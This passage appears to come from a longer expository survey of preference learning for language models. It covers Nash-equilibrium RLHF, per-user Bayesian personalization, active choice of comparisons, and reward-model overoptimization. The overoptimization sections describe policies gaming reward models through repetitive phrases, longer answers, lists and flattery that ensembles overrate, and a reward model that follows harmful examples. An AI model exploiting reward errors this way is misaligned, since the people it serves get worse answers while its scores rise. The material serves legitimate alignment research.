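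A mixture does not make people happier on average, though. In Condorcet's example, always giving A gives a third of users their favourite answer, and so does the equal mixture. The mixture only ensures that no group always gets its last choice. To do better, the system would need information about which group a user belongs to.

To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues trained a policy by policy gradient. The reward came from the preference model's comparison of the policy's answer with an opponent's. The opponent was a blend of the current policy and the reference model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, their best version beat an ordinary RLHF policy 60% of the time, and a version that played against itself won 49% of the time. They say they did not intend the comparison to show that either approach is superior, since the two relied on different learned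 models.

Later work has dealt mainly with convergence and data. Policies trained in such games can circle around the equilibrium without settling. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) studies taking a trial step before each real one, while *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) anchors each update to a moving average of earlier policies. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that the standard iterative approach can perform exponentially worse during learning as τ shrinks, because the policy doesn't explore enough. If its total shortfall grew as e^(1/τ), for example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 would multiply it by about 8,000. Their method removes this exponential dependence by exploring deliberately.

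The practical results are harder to interpret. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization in runs dating from 2024. Over three rounds, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. However, GPT-4o was the judge and had also supplied the ratings and some of the example answers, so it may have favoured policies that had learned from it.

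The practical algorithm also lacks the theory's guarantees. An AI annotator gives each answer a numerical rating, and DPO then trains the policy on pairs whose ratings differ widely. Preferences derived from these ratings can't form a cycle, so the ratings restore the single score that the theory was designed to avoid. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether representing cycles improves a language model.

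Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the score and add a second term for cycles:

log-odds of preferring A to B = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B), where c(A, B) = −c(B, A)

In the two-thirds cycle, the scores are equal, and the cyclic term c gives each answer an advantage of 0.69 over the one it beats. A fourth answer that beats all three only needs a higher score. An earlier model that used only the cyclic term couldn't always represent such a winner. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, adding the cyclic term improved results by, for example, 1.23% with a small Gemma model. This suggests that a single score already captures most of what the test measures.

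Bayes' rule doesn't require single scores either. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) presents a Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry that allows intransitive preferences. With such a likelihood, the posterior would concentrate on the cycle instead of on equal scores.

### Hidden groups

Disagreement between groups can make a shared score misleading even when the judgments contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. As in the earlier 70–30 example, the shared score gap settles at the value that matches the overall split, here ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. After a thousand judgments, a Bayesian system would estimate the gap at 0.41 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is a narrow range around a value that describes neither group.

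Asking everyone twice would distinguish this population from one in which everyone randomly chooses A 60% of the time. Everyone in the firm groups would repeat their choice, while only 52% of the random choosers would. Reward models usually can't make this distinction because their training data doesn't link judgments to raters.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the date, or which of two instructions the rater was following. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average probability of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat.

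The Borda count can rank answers differently from a majority vote. Suppose an answer C is added to the same 60–40 split, and the majority ranks the answers A, B, C while the minority ranks them B, C, A. A still beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average is 0.60. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.70. B's fitted score is now about 0.3 points higher than A's, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and nobody likes C best.

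There is a case for choosing B, since everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning method contains some rule for making collective decisions, whether or not its designers intended one. The rule that selects B also gives people a reason to lie. If the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.40 and A would win.

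Borda counts also take little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. Average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, but four out of five judgments go against including it, so the reward model learns to score answers higher without it. They prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons don't always determine which answer has the highest average value, so no better way of fitting the comparisons solves this in general.

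A system can at least detect the disagreement. Distributional preference learning does this by giving each answer a range of scores instead of one. The range represents differences between contexts, not a lack of data, so unlike the width of a posterior, it doesn't shrink as judgments accumulate. In one test, some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the model was trained on both kinds of judgment without labels to distinguish them, the answers themselves accounted for only 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

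The range can also make a policy more cautious. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range cut this to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. A helpful but harmful answer has a wide range, so its worst plausible score is low.

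### Tastes that change

Time is another kind of hidden context. Suppose a user gives terse answers a thumbs up 80% of the time over a hundred judgments, then changes jobs and approves of them only 20% of the time. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior just before the change is about Beta(81,21), with mean 0.79. The model assumes that the user's taste is constant, so it treats the new judgments as chance variation, and the mean falls to 0.5 only after about a hundred more.

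Forgetting old judgments speeds this up. If the system multiplies both counts by 0.9 before each judgment, they settle at around Beta(8,2). After the change of taste, the mean falls below 0.5 in only about seven judgments, on average. However, the estimate remains permanently uncertain, with a standard deviation of around 0.12. Without forgetting, the standard deviation would fall to 0.04 after the first hundred judgments and keep shrinking. Gaussian filters get the same effect as forgetting by adding a little variance before every update. In the earlier brevity example, adding 0.01 each time would keep the variance of the weight at about 0.2, however many near-even choices the user made.

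Someone has to choose how quickly the system forgets older judgments, and judgments can appear to drift for several reasons. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study in which five annotators read research papers and marked the uses of a common rhetorical device that annoyed them. To measure drift, the researchers showed each annotator 40 early items again later in each batch, under new labels. They warn that labelling can make people better at noticing certain uses, and one annotator reported such effects. The system should then give later judgments more weight, because they may be better informed, but it should give them less weight if the session was tiring.

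Forgetting old judgments also works badly when a user's tastes alternate. A user may want terse answers about code and long ones about history, and a filter that forgets has to relearn the user's taste each time the subject changes. Recording the subject as part of the context avoids this.

### One posterior per user

A separate posterior for each user addresses the problem of hidden groups directly. Suppose the system knows that 60% of users prefer style A and 40% style B, and that everyone picks their preferred style 90% of the time. If a new user picks B, the probability that they belong to the B group rises from 0.40 to 0.86, and a second B raises it to 0.98. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the system either puts its conclusion in the prompt or uses it to choose between answers.

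*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to hypotheses written in ordinary English, such as "prefers concise implementation details". The system keeps five weighted hypotheses for each user. When the user picks one of several answers, GPT-5 scores all the answers as someone fitting each hypothesis would, and a Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into choice probabilities. The system then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the user's actual choice under that hypothesis.

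This only approximates Bayes' rule. The likelihood is a language model's estimate of how a person who fits the hypothesis would choose. The system also revises its hypotheses to fit new evidence before scoring them on that same evidence, so one choice can count twice.

Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 people from PRISM. After 20 turns of conversation, it predicted their choices with 61% accuracy. The best baseline, which kept a running summary of the user's preferences, reached 54%. On simulated users from another dataset, PersonaMem-v2, the figures were 38% and 30%.

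Much of the advantage came from choosing which judgments to use. HyperTrace skipped 49% of the PRISM turns, such as greetings and cases where one answer was simply better, because they revealed little about personal taste. Without this filter, accuracy fell to 51%. Removing the long-term memory, its topic labels or the gradual merging of new conclusions into it reduced accuracy to 55–56%. These tests all kept the reweighting, so they don't show how much it contributes by itself.

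The memory also handles changing tastes. HyperTrace stores hypotheses by topic and retrieves the relevant ones when the subject changes. At the end of a session, it blends the new weights into the old ones, giving the session more influence if it had more usable judgments and a clearer result. For example, a session with three usable turns and final weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would contribute 46% of the blend. Earlier sessions therefore lose influence quickly, although the topic labels limit this effect on unrelated subjects. Among the 20 people who changed topics most often, accuracy was 53%, compared with 42% for the summary baseline.

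### Learning the prior from other people

The example with two groups worked quickly because the system already knew which groups existed. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies how to learn such a prior from scratch. The setting is an AI tutor with six teaching styles, including rigorous proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. Students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the tutor shows answers in two styles and the student picks one.

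Their method, CODuel, describes each student by seven weights: one for each style, and a seventh for how closely the student's choices follow a separate model's rating of which style suits the question. Its prior is a mixture of Gaussians fitted to earlier students, plus a broad component for students unlike any seen before. After n students, the broad component has at least 20/(20 + n) of the prior's weight, which is 71% after eight students and 5% after 350. During a session, CODuel updates each Gaussian with a Laplace approximation and reweights the components by how well they predicted the student's choices.

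The researchers measured regret, the amount by which the two displayed answers fell short of the best one for that student. They subtracted the regret that no system could avoid, because every system had to show two different styles. The table gives the share of the remaining regret that each method removed, compared with showing random pairs.

| Method | Eight new profiles | Mixed traits | Mixed traits and quirks |
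|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best competing method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| HierTS, which learns the population's average | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| CODuel without learning from other students | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best linear rule for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the eight new profiles, the method that learned an average from earlier students did worse than one that learned about each student alone. Puech and colleagues suggest that its prior pulled its estimates towards a mean that suited few of the students. A single Gaussian with a learned spread did as well as their mixture in development tests, so the benefit came from knowing how widely students vary, not from dividing them into types.

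An example shows why the spread matters. Suppose 60% of all judgments favour terse answers. A Beta(6,4) prior describes users who are mostly close to that average, while a Beta(0.6,0.4) prior describes users who nearly all have strong tastes one way or the other. Under both priors, the probability that a new user gives a terse answer a thumbs up is 0.60. After that user gives three terse answers a thumbs down, the probability falls to 0.46 under the first prior and 0.15 under the second.

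CODuel uses the prior it learned from other students only while that prior predicts completed sessions better than learning about each student alone. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, removing this check raised regret to 13% above the level for learning alone. The researchers offer no guarantee against harmful transfer, and they assume that a student's tastes stay fixed during a session.

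A language model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated all the students in the main results. When two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the described students, the simulator agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the simulator follows the student profiles, but not that real students choose the same way.

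Personalization doesn't require Bayesian inference. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the language model unchanged, but trains a small neural reward model for each user and refits it to all of that user's judgments after each new judgment. The reward model steers the choice of each word. The system generates one answer to suit its current estimate of the user's preferences, and a second with a bonus for words whose value is uncertain, so that the user's choice between the two is informative.

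T-POP's fitting penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, and its bonus works much like the width of a posterior, but it keeps only a point estimate of the reward and starts from scratch with every user. CODuel's ablation suggests that starting from scratch can hurt performance when users share some structure. T-POP's experiments don't test this with real people, because GPT-4o simulated the user.

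### Examples in the prompt

Another approach trains a reward model to infer a user's preferences from examples. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) call theirs variational in-context reward modeling (ICRM) in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. The model takes several earlier comparisons with their winners, followed by a new pair of answers, and returns a Beta distribution over the probability that the first answer in the new pair is preferable. Different examples produce different verdicts without any change to the network's weights.

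ICRM is Bayesian mainly in how it is trained. It learns to produce an approximate posterior in a single step, rather than multiplying a prior by a likelihood term for each example as Bayesian systems normally do. This is known as amortized variational inference. Training rewards distributions that give the correct answer a high probability and penalizes those that differ from a prior. The appropriate prior depends on the examples in a way nobody can calculate, so ICRM uses a uniform one instead.

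This procedure doesn't guarantee that the network treats examples as Bayes' rule would. For instance, the order of the examples could change its output. Its confidence also depends partly on a design choice, the weight λ on the penalty. If the network minimizes the training loss, the two Beta counts always add up to 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples. With eight examples and the λ of 0.1 that the researchers preferred, the total is 82, even if the examples contradict each other. The width of a true posterior would depend on what the examples showed.

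The prior still helped. The researchers reversed the winners in some examples and checked whether the model's verdicts shifted in proportion. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 0.10 with the full method and 0.25 without the penalty.

ICRM's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as the 70.2% an ordinary reward model scored without any. Its advantage is that the examples can change which answers it prefers. This is useful for matters of taste but dangerous for matters of safety. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, ICRM followed them up to 89% of the time.

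### Whose mistakes the system learns

Pooling raters' judgments protects against individual mistakes but suppresses minority preferences. If 10% of raters prefer B to A, a shared reward model scores A 2.2 points higher. A policy that was equally likely to give either answer before training with τ = 0.1 would then give B less than once in a billion answers, even to the people who prefer it. With a separate posterior for each person, those people would get B after a few clicks.

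With so few clicks, however, the result depends heavily on the prior. In the example with two groups, the prior leaves out users with no preference. Such a user has a one in four chance of picking B twice, and the system would then assign a 98% probability to their being in the B group. CODuel's broad component reduces this risk, but its share shrinks as more students arrive.

An early mistake can also prevent its own correction. If a system wrongly infers that a user likes short answers, it may show only short ones. A choice between two equally short answers has the same probability whatever the user thinks about length, so it provides no evidence of the mistake. T-POP's exploratory answers and CODuel's rule of always showing two different styles help to keep producing evidence that could correct such mistakes.

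More seriously, the user may be mistaken. A student who prefers to be given the solution may learn less than one who has to work it out, and Puech and colleagues say a real tutor should combine preferences with measures of learning. Personal profiles can also reveal things that users want left out. One simulated user in PersonaMem-v2 had asked the assistant not to remember that they read African classics. HyperTrace recorded the restriction but also stored closely related hypotheses about postcolonial literature, which ended up in the user's profile.

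Clicks alone can't distinguish an unusual taste from an error. Someone who keeps choosing answers with the same factual mistake produces the same likelihood terms as someone who likes an unusual style. The designer can limit the effect of such errors by restricting what the personal parameters describe. CODuel's seven weights can only select a teaching style, so no sequence of clicks can train it to treat a false theorem as true. HyperTrace's hypotheses are free text and have no such limit.

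## What keeping track of uncertainty gains

Supporters of Bayesian methods claim that a posterior has two practical benefits over a point estimate. They say it can show which question to ask a rater next, and that it can reveal that a score is unreliable before a policy learns to exploit it. Experiments with language models give mixed support to the first claim. The second holds for only some kinds of error.

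### Choosing the next question

Asking about a pair whose outcome is hard to predict may teach the system little about the user. Suppose, as before, that a user's taste for brevity, w, is equally likely to be +1, 0 or −1, and that β = 1. The system can show two answers that are equal in length or that differ by one unit or three. The predictions below are for the first answer, which is the shorter one if the lengths differ.

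| Difference in length | Predictions if w = +1, 0, −1 | Average | Variance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One unit | 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.11 bits |
| Three units | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.48 bits |

The average prediction is 50–50 for every pair. When the lengths are equal, every plausible value of w predicts 50%, so the user's choice can't change the posterior, however often the system asks. When the lengths differ by three units, the predictions differ widely, and a single choice nearly rules out one of the values. A system that stored only the point estimate w = 0 would predict 50% for all three pairs and would have no basis for choosing which to ask about.

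Expected information gain is the average amount by which a judgment will reduce the uncertainty in the posterior:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probability p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how unpredictable the choice is to the system. The second measures the unpredictability that would remain if the system knew w, which comes from the rater's inconsistency.

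Calculating this for every possible pair can be slow, so many systems measure disagreement instead, usually as the variance of predictions across a sample of plausible models. The two measures give similar rankings for pairs whose average prediction is close to 50%.

Thompson sampling, which the hearing-aid system used to try new settings, instead favours options that are likely to be the best. Double Thompson sampling, the version for comparisons, draws two sets of parameters from the posterior and shows the best answer under each. Suppose two answers are clearly bad, but plausible parameters give different rankings of the two. Expected information gain would favour asking about them, while double Thompson sampling would hardly ever show them because neither is likely to be the best.

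Which question is most useful also depends on what the system needs to know. Suppose it is 95% sure that A leads B by between 1 and 5 points, and that C's lead over D is between −0.5 and 0.7. The first range is wider, but A wins anywhere within it, while the second range includes wins for both C and D. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a system trying to predict the winner of every pair should therefore ask about C and D. They report that their methods needed fewer judgments than existing ones on real and synthetic data. The drawback is that close contests take many judgments to settle. Whether a pair is tied or 0.1 points apart hardly matters to the user, but with β = 1, telling the two apart takes about 1,600 judgments of that pair, unless other pairs also provide evidence.

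### Matching 200,000 judgments with 20,000

The strongest evidence for choosing questions by uncertainty is a March 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They measured how often the trained policy's answers beat the original model's on 1,000 other prompts.

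Their reward model has one main head, a small network that turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. They added 100 more heads to serve as an approximate posterior. Each is the sum of two small networks with random starting weights, and training adjusts only one of them. The fixed network keeps the heads different from each other where the judgments provide little evidence. All the additions increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

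For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. Each head predicts the winner of every pair, and the system shows the rater the pair whose predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those two would reveal almost nothing. They varied most for "positive" and "Neutral."

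With fewer than 20,000 judgments, this method matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. Offline RLHF here means collecting all the judgments on the original model's answers, then training the reward model, then the policy.

That tenfold gain comes from two changes. The first is online updating, in which the system adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every 64 judgments, so raters always judge recent answers. The second is using uncertainty to choose pairs. In tests by Asghari and colleagues, online updating with randomly chosen pairs did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing pairs by variance did better still. They show both gains as curves without giving a number for either, so it would be wrong to credit the whole tenfold gain to the posterior.

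Online updating also needed a correction, because earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The policy's reward was the predicted probability that an answer would beat its rival, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, to this reward prevented the collapse.

The researchers also project a 1,000-fold gain, with one million judgments matching one billion for offline RLHF. This is an extrapolation, and nobody has run either experiment. It comes from fitting the curve

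win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the existing results, where n is the number of judgments and a and b are fitted constants. The projection is very sensitive to b. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 judgments to 1,000 at one million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at one million would be only about 230.

The raters were simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgments scored each pair of answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula converted the scores into a random choice. The errors in these choices therefore matched the learner's assumptions, with none of the inconsistency that fatigue or other causes produce in human raters. The same simulator also measured the win rates, so if it was biased toward some style of answer, a policy that exploited the bias would have looked better.

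The experiment is evidence against dropping the reward model. The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from the judgments, as online versions of DPO do. The best version of this approach improved somewhat on offline RLHF but wasn't competitive with their online method. One likely reason is that a reward model lets the policy learn from answers that nobody has judged. Their reward model scored 2,048 answers for every 64 judgments. It also represents the system's uncertainty, through 100 heads that serve as alternative reward models.

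The DeepMind group had found signs of this benefit earlier. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used double Thompson sampling with a similar network and needed far fewer queries to reach high performance. They updated only the reward model, not the language model.

### Smaller tests and negative results

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes a method, Bayesian RLHF, that obtains a posterior with less computation. It trains an ordinary reward model, then applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters, and keeps point estimates for the other layers. To form a question, the system picks the best answer under one draw from the posterior, then picks a rival to compare it with. A setting, α, determines whether the system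 favours strong rivals (α = 1) or rivals for which the outcome of the comparison is most uncertain (α = 0).

They tested it on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model in place of human raters:

| Judgments | Random pairs | Bayesian RLHF, best α | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 59.7% (α = 0.5) | 3 |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 63.5% (α = 1) | 1 |

The percentages are the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons. All five values of α beat random pairs in both tests, which is encouraging. However, accuracy with random pairs fell when the reward model had two and a half times as much data, so chance probably affected the results considerably. The best setting in the larger test also ignored uncertainty when choosing the rival. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model is accurate enough. They did not test whether the better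 reward models led to better policies.

Other studies have found little or no benefit. PreferenceEKF gained no significant advantage from informative comparisons, and Gleave and Irving reported in 2022 that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random for language reward models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for online DPO on models with up to seven billion parameters. Its selection method gave no consistent improvement in win rate and made each cycle of questions and updates take about 20 times as long. The method did prevent some collapses. With one safety judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general tests when the pairs were random, but lost none when the method selected them.

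This is weak evidence against using a posterior, because Oh and colleagues did not use one. They chose the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. A policy's answers may vary because many are equally good, in which case there is nothing to learn from asking which is better.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing pairs from answers by 30 language models. Pairs with a large predicted difference in quality made better training data than pairs chosen by standard methods, including maximum uncertainty and double Thompson sampling. One of the paper's new methods draws two reward functions from the approximate posterior and pairs the best answer under one with the worst under the other. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from fixed selection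 rules with as little as a sixth of the judgments, all of which came from a language model.

The question from which a system learns most about the rater may not give the best example for training a policy. DPO works well with pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality, and less well when near-equal pairs count as ordinary wins. But Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs with large differences also trained better reward models, which is hard to reconcile with Zhao and Jun's advice to ask about closely matched answers. The pool of answers may explain part of the conflict, because 30 models of very different ability can supply pairs with much larger differences than one policy would normally produce.

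### Overoptimization

The second claimed benefit comes after people are no longer being asked for their preferences, when a policy trains on the reward model's scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimization" to mean optimizing a learned score so heavily that the true objective suffers. The reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, falls.

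Measuring this with human raters would have required a huge number of judgments, so they used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

They tried two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays the same, but the system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed these curves:

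- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting value at 2.7 times the peak distance. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the best gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

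Random errors explain only part of the problem. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores four points above average is then expected to be only two points better than average. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. For quality to fall as the score rises, the errors must behave differently, for example by growing as the policy moves towards unusual answers.

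Leaving out the reward model does not solve this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted those results well. Recent theoretical work examines how far a policy can safely move for a given number of judgments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) says earlier work often left out this question.

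### Penalizing uncertain scores

A posterior over reward models gives each answer a range of scores, which should be wide for answers unlike any that raters have seen. A simple way to use it is to replace the score with

average score − k × standard deviation

where k sets the degree of caution. If answer A has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and answer B has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, then with k = 1 the policy prefers A, by 2.8 to 2. Uncertainty thus has opposite effects at the two stages. It makes a pair worth asking about, but it makes an answer less attractive to give.

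Bayes' rule does not require this caution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers two ways to turn a distribution of scores into one effective score: averaging over the distribution, and guarding against unfavourable distributions close to it. These can have opposite effects on uncertain answers. For a score r that is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, averaging exp(r/τ), the factor that multiplies the reference model in the optimal policy, gives an effective score of m + v/(2τ), which favours uncertain answers. Guarding against unfavourable distributions gives m − v/(2λ), which penalises them, and a smaller λ allows for worse distributions. A developer who chooses the second method judges that overestimates do more harm than underestimates.

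Two studies from 2024 found that penalties help. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied the Laplace approximation to the small set of weights that LoRA adds to a model to fine-tune it. They reproduced Gao's design with a 70-million-parameter proxy and a seven-billion-parameter gold model. One overoptimized policy, asked to name a company that gives back to the community, repeated phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality". The proxy scored this answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

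To test the penalty, Yang and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used best-of-n sampling. With an ordinary proxy, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance reduced this decline. An ensemble of proxies also helped, and combining it with the Laplace penalty worked better than the ensemble alone.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five sets of LoRA weights and added a term to the loss to keep them different. On dialogue data with Llama2-7B, they compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of a single reward model:

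| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Ensemble with diversity term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

All three models were poorly calibrated, since perfect calibration would give an error of zero, but the figures also depend on how the researchers rescaled the scores. With a smaller model on summaries, the diversity term made almost no difference to either measure.

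In Zhai and colleagues' summarization test, averaging the ensemble's scores did not prevent overoptimization, but subtracting the uncertainty did, and it raised the gold score. They acknowledge that this penalty may also keep the policy away from good answers that are slightly unusual.

### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble can warn of an error only if its members disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the members need to be. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling, the win rate over the original policy was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members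 came from five separate pretrainings.

Even the separately pretrained models shared the same errors. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected dialogue answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. When the policy was trained for factual accuracy instead, its summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem.

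Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suggest that the type of network Asghari and colleagues later used may have the same weakness. Its 100 heads use the same internal representation, so they share more than Eisenstein's separately pretrained models did. If that representation barely distinguishes confident writing from correct writing, all the heads may fail to separate the two.

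Adding more models does little when their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how many independent models an ensemble is worth:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

J is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and 100 models are equivalent to 1.98.

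They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Write each model's score as

score = true quality + error

If an answer's true quality were higher by any amount h and every model's error were lower by h, all the scores would stay the same, and so would the disagreement between them. Suppose five reward models each score flattering answers two points too high. Five accurate models would give the same scores if flattery really improved answers by two points, so we can't tell from the scores which is true.

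Searching for high-scoring answers makes such errors more harmful because it favors the answers that the models overrate most. Afrin and Shihab show that, under their assumptions about the errors, the upper limit on the expected overstatement grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of answers searched. Searching 1,000 answers instead of ten therefore multiplies the part of the limit that depends on K by about 1.7.

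Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence about quality. One extra judge is not enough, because its own mistakes look like an error that all the other models share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks with unrelated weaknesses, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate judge. Finding two such checks is much harder for tone or tact, where no program can verify the answer.

The same limit applies to an exact posterior. Its width measures the spread of parameter values within the model, and all of those values share the model's assumptions. In the earlier flattery example, the posterior for the value of flattery stayed wide only because the likelihood had a separate term for flattery's appeal.
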